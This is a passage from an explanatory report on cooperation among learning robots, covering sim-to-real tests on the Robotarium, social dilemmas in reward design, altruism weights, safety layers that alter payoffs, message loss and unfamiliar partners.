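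Paying owners for the fuel they save others would address the dilemma directly. The payer would need to know how much each car had saved the drivers behind it, which is the car's difference reward. Even with 276 cameras on I-24, the researchers couldn't measure that saving for the whole fleet. An authority could more easily pay for something it can observe, such as the hours a controller was switched on, but it would then pay as much for an hour on an empty road as for an hour in heavy waves.

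## Physical testbeds: what happens when policies leave the simulator

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same encounter between robots many times, with and without a particular reward, which the researchers on I-24 could not do. Engineers usually train a policy in a simulator and then run it on physical robots, as with SYLPH's eight robots. This is called sim-to-real transfer. But most laboratory robots share one goal, so their success shows that a policy can control real wheeled robots without showing how it would handle a conflict of interest.

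### JaxRobotarium

The Robotarium is a testbed of up to 20 small wheeled robots that researchers anywhere can use remotely, free of charge. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxRobotarium*, built a fast simulator for it and a simple route from the simulator to the robots:

1. The policy receives the robots' positions and outputs a waypoint for each robot.
2. A controller turns the waypoint into a forward speed and a turning rate.
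3. A safety layer, called a barrier certificate, adjusts any commands that could lead to a collision.
4. After training, a program converts the network into a form the testbed can run and packs the files into a folder for upload.

The simulator produces the same paths as the Robotarium's older simulator but runs 10,000 steps in 9 milliseconds instead of 1,425. Training covers up to 20 times as many steps in the same time.

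Jain and colleagues trained four learning algorithms on eight tasks and ran the best policy from each pairing of algorithm and task five times on the robots. The table shows the results for IPPO, in which each robot learns without a central critic. The simulated figures also come from five runs.

| Task | What earns or loses reward | Measure | Simulator | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Transport | Two robots' distance from a goal zone, and time | Success | 100% | 100% |
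| Discovery | Landmarks sensed and tagged | Landmarks tagged | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Material Transport | Material loaded and dropped off, and time | Material left (lower is better) | 26.7 | 12.4 |
| Warehouse | 1 per package loaded, 3 per delivery | Deliveries | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Navigation | All robots' distances from their own goals | Success | 100% | 100% |
| Foraging | Level of each resource collected | Resources collected | 1.2 | 2.0 |
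| Predator Prey | 10 per tag on a fleeing prey | Tags | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Continuous-RWARE | 1 per requested shelf delivered | Deliveries | 0 | 0 |

Two other algorithms had larger gaps in Predator Prey. PQN fell from 4.4 tags in the simulator to 1.4 on the robots, while QMIX rose from 0.4 to 3.6. With only five runs each, chance could explain much of this. Jain and colleagues also noticed that a small difference in a robot's position could make the prey flee in another direction, which changed the rest of the chase. A simulator that models each robot accurately therefore may not model a group accurately.

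In matching tests, adding random noise to the robots' actions during training raised PQN's tags from 3.0 to 6.7 in the simulator and from 1.6 to 4.7 on the robots. The share of tags lost in the transfer fell from 47% to 30%, although the absolute gap between simulator and robots grew. For QMIX, that gap almost closed, but its score on the robots fell from 2.6 to 1.8.

### Does any of the tasks contain a dilemma?

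In the warehouse task, the whole team earns the reward for each delivery. A robot that blocks another lowers both robots' rewards equally, so it has nothing to gain from blocking. Successful deliveries on hardware therefore don't show what the same robots would do if each earned reward only for its own packages. The other tasks also reward group results. Robots trained with IPPO learn independently, but from the same group rewards.

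Under the payoff conditions from the aisle example, greed requires T > R, and a social dilemma also requires R > S. A team reward gives both robots the same payoff when one cooperates and the other defects, so T equals S and the two conditions can't both be true.

Fear (P > S) is still possible. In Foraging, some resources may need two robots. If one robot waits at such a resource while its partner collects a light one, the team earns less than if both had collected light ones. This resembles a Stag Hunt, but neither robot profits at the other's expense. None of the eight tasks contains a conflict of interest.

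Navigation could easily become a social dilemma, since its robots already have separate goals. A designer would only have to penalize each robot for its own distance instead of everybody's. *AssemblyGrid v1* (Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt, 2026), a newer benchmark for robot production lines, is also fully cooperative and runs only in an abstract simulator.

### Exploring robots that weigh each other's risk

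Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, gave robots on a Robotarium separate interests. Four robots explore a hazardous area, and each scores

own utility = information gained − overlap with the others' paths − λ × risk along its path

Here λ is the robot's value, so a valuable robot loses more from the same danger. Part of the danger comes from not knowing what lies ahead, so a robot that explores first makes the area safer for those that follow. A selfish robot ignores that benefit. An altruistic one maximises

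own utility + sum of (other's λ / own λ) × other's utility

The weights form an altruism matrix, with a row for each robot and a column for each robot whose utility it considers. In one test, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. A low-value robot gives a high-value one a weight of 40/15 = 2.67, which corresponds to an SVO of about 69°. In the other direction, the weight is 0.375 and the SVO is about 21°.

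Value counts twice in this formula, because the other robot's utility already multiplies its risk by its value. A low-value robot weighs 15 × (the risk it takes on) against 2.67 × 40 × (the risk it spares a high-value robot). Leaving information and overlap aside, it will accept up to 7.1 times as much risk as it removes, whereas the ratio of the two values would justify only 2.67 times as much. A designer who set λ from purchase prices would therefore expose cheap robots to more risk than the prices justify.

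Butler and colleagues compared altruistic and selfish robots in simulation, with 50 trials for five combinations of values:

- *Uncertainty:* both kinds of team explored the map about equally well.
- *Risk:* altruism lowered the risk weighted by value when the robots had high or mixed values.
- *Distance:* altruistic robots generally kept further apart, which was the most consistent improvement.

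Butler and colleagues explain that altruism changed which robots took risks, rather than simply making the team more cautious. Every trial used the same starting positions and hazards, and only small random changes to the planner's initial guess varied, so the results are weak evidence about other maps.

The robots in Butler and colleagues' work plan but do not learn. Each announces its intended path, then improves it step by step using formulas the designers supplied. In a representative hardware run, the robots explored the area while keeping a safe distance. The comparison with selfish robots was only in simulation, so the hardware run shows that real robots can follow altruistic plans, but not that altruism helped them.

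### Robots with separate goals at a doorway

The conflict was plainer in the experiments in *Decentralized Social Navigation with Non-Cooperative Robots via Bi-Level Optimization* (Chandra, Menon and colleagues, 2023), where each robot had an incentive to go first. Small racing cars, a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot had to pass through a half-metre doorway, and cars also had to cross an intersection.

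An auction set the order, and each robot divided its top speed by its place in the queue, so the second robot drove at half speed and the third at one third. Without an order, the physical robots collided or deadlocked every time. With an order, two cars got through the doorway at three of five speed combinations. The two failures came when the speeds departed from the rule, which suggests that a robot could easily undo the arrangement by driving faster than its assigned speed.

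Chandra and colleagues tested learned policies only in a simulator, with three to ten robots. CADRL is a standard learned method for avoiding collisions.

| Method | Learned | Success at doorway | Success at intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Yes | 32% | 20% |
| CADRL with memory | Yes | 0% | 28% |
| Rewards for forming a queue | Yes | 44% | 56% |
| Planner without an order | No | 4% | 16% |
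| Planner with an order | No | 76% | 96% |

The learned policies failed mostly by getting stuck. CADRL had no collisions at the doorway, but about two thirds of its runs there failed. Chandra and colleagues report a 44% advantage for the planner, which is its percentage-point lead over CADRL at the doorway. Its lead over the best learned method was 32 points at the doorway and 40 at the intersection.

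The training reward may have contributed. A robot gained 100 points for reaching its goal, but if no robot made real progress for 100 steps, every robot that had not yet reached its goal lost 100,000. The penalty was probably meant to prevent standoffs, but it also gave each robot a strong reason to go first.

These failures happened before any transfer to hardware, so they aren't evidence of a gap between simulator and reality. The planner could also fail in simulation. Its success rates fell to 48% and 44% when Chandra and colleagues changed how speed depended on a robot's turn.

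### Rewards that other robots can't see

Cooperation learned in simulation can fail on real robots in two ways. A fixed policy can fail because the robots receive different information than in simulation or their commands have different effects. If the robots keep learning, an error in the rewards can slowly undo the cooperation.

Outside a simulator, robots often can't see the rewards other robots receive. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* estimate those rewards from their own. In the game Clean Up with five agents, one group using this method produced about 12% less than the most productive group with access to the true rewards. But it divided the cleaning and the apples almost equally, while at least one agent in the more productive group earned nothing.

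That version stopped cooperating when each agent could see only the 15 × 15 grid of squares around it. Its estimate relied partly on a forecast of each agent's future, and the narrow view made the forecast misleading. Another version, which used the estimates to adjust how strongly agents learned from each action, kept cooperating.

Moderate differences in values did less damage. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly as the rest, the group earned about as much as agents that saw the true rewards. The method can't handle agents that earn reward from different events, such as a delivery robot and a cleaning robot. During training it also gives every agent the others' observations, but one company's robot can't access another's camera feeds. These results come from simulation, and no hardware experiment appears to isolate the effect of hidden rewards.

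### Late and lost messages

If a message arrives 100 milliseconds late, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second is already 3 cm from its reported position, and a car moving at 20 metres per second is 2 metres from its reported position. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) adds a filter that estimates the current situation when messages are late or missing, so engineers don't have to retrain the policy.

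Some recent policies tolerate considerable disruption to communication. In *EgoSwarm* (2026), losing 30% of messages and adding 100 milliseconds of delay reduced average success from 72.2% to 66.7%. Robots in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of a run, but only one robot finished when it was off for 95%.

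Some robot teams coordinate without exchanging messages. In *CHORUS* (2026), for example, each robot watches its teammates and acts on its own observations. Large differences in network delay can still make the robots' actions fall out of sync, because each robot's commands may come from a remote computer.

These tests measure coordination on a task. Lost messages could do further harm where they carry the incentive itself, as in DRIVE, in which robots exchange reward differences while they learn. Suppose robot A habitually leaves the boxes in the aisle for B to clear. A's reward falls from 0 to −3 only if its message reaches B and B's reply comes back. If each message arrives with probability q, A scores −3q² on average, compared with −1 for clearing. Clearing is the better choice only when

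q² > 1/3, so q > 0.58

A would therefore learn to leave the boxes if more than about 42% of messages were lost. No hardware test of this effect seems to exist. A policy that had finished learning would be unaffected, because it would no longer use the reward.

### Safety layers that change the payoffs

A barrier certificate limits how fast two robots can approach each other, and the limit falls as the gap closes. It makes the smallest change to their commands that meets this limit. For example, when two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, the gap might be allowed to shrink by at most 0.2 metres per second at a given moment.

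| Speeds proposed by A and B (m/s) | Speeds after correction (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared changes in speed, slows both robots by the same amount. If A pushes while the other robot is careful, A doubles its speed and the other robot stops. If both push, they go no slower than two careful robots would.

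Without the safety layer, two pushy robots might crash, so even a selfish robot has a reason to hold back. The layer removes that reason by preventing crashes. If frequent corrections also cause a little wear, two pushy robots do slightly worse than two careful ones, and sharing the doorway becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Experiments have confirmed that safety layers distort learning, but not yet that they create dilemmas on hardware. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trained simulated robots behind such a layer using a common learning algorithm. When the layer was removed, robots collided in 98% of runs. A dangerous command and a safe one had often led to the same corrected movement, so the robots never learned the difference. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar decline for a single robot.

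To fix this, Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies to learn from the corrected commands and to copy the layer's responses in artificial near-collisions. Policies that used only local observations then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs without the layer. They also flew up to five small quadrotors this way. Because each robot received an individual reward for reaching its own goal and avoiding collisions, this is a rare hardware test without a team reward. However, it measured safety and not willingness to give way.

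JaxRobotarium's policies also trained with a safety layer that corrected their commands, and the collision penalty had a weight of zero. The lack of collisions is therefore evidence that the layer works, and the policies might do badly without it. The simulator and the testbed use different programs to calculate the corrections, so the same command can produce different movements.

A shield, a layer that adjusts the probabilities of a policy's actions, can encourage cooperation if the designer builds a social norm into it. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the probability of each action by how well it satisfied a rule, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. If an agent would cooperate half the time, and the rule rates cooperating at 0.9 and defecting at 0.3, the shielded agent cooperates 75% of the time.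 These shields improved cooperation in simulated games, including a Stag Hunt and a public goods game, and shielded agents could influence unshielded ones.

Designers can detect the problem by counting how often the layer overrides the policy. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) uses this measure for teams of 20 to 100 simulated robots. A high rate would be a sign that the policy depends on the layer.

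### Partners the robot has never met

Robots that train together develop habits that a newcomer doesn't share. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* tested this with three pursuers chasing two evaders that moved twice as fast. Two of the pursuers used policies drawn from an unfamiliar pool. Methods that train with fixed teams succeeded at most 40% of the time, while HOLA, which keeps adding new partners and environments during training, succeeded 82% of the time.

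HOLA's advantage nearly disappeared when the obstacles were also new and randomly placed. It succeeded in 44% of those runs, compared with 43% for the next best method, and more than half ended in collisions. The policies also ran on real drones and four-legged robots without further training. The percentages seem to come from simulation. On hardware, a motion-capture system supplied every robot's position and a central planner sent the commands.

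Humans can be unfamiliar partners too. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), teams of humanoid robots carried objects without exchanging network messages, and a person could take one robot's place. The teams succeeded in 92 of 100 physical trials, though in only seven of ten on stairs. All partners shared the goal of delivering the object, so none had an incentive to leave the lifting to the others.

Much of the other research on unfamiliar partners remains in simulation. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training an agent and creating teammates that expose its weaknesses. *Assistax* (2025) trains an assistive robot with five simulated people and tests it with 625 others, whose preferences may differ from those in training.

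*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) explains that research on teamwork with strangers assumes a common objective, so the agents' interests never conflict. This usual definition of the problem leaves out social dilemmas. There still seems to be no hardware test in which a learned cooperator meets an unfamiliar robot that gains by exploiting it.

### Energy and wear

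No experiment appears to have measured how battery use or wear changes cooperation among learning robots. JaxRobotarium's rewards include neither. Butler and colleagues mention that future altruism weights could account for remaining energy and robot health.

If a chore uses energy that the simulator leaves out, robots must share more of their reward before they will cooperate, as in the earlier example from the simulated commons. Robots whose policy is fixed will still do the chore, and their owner will pay for the extra energy. Robots that keep learning from a reward that penalizes this energy use may gradually stop, even when the chore still benefits the group.
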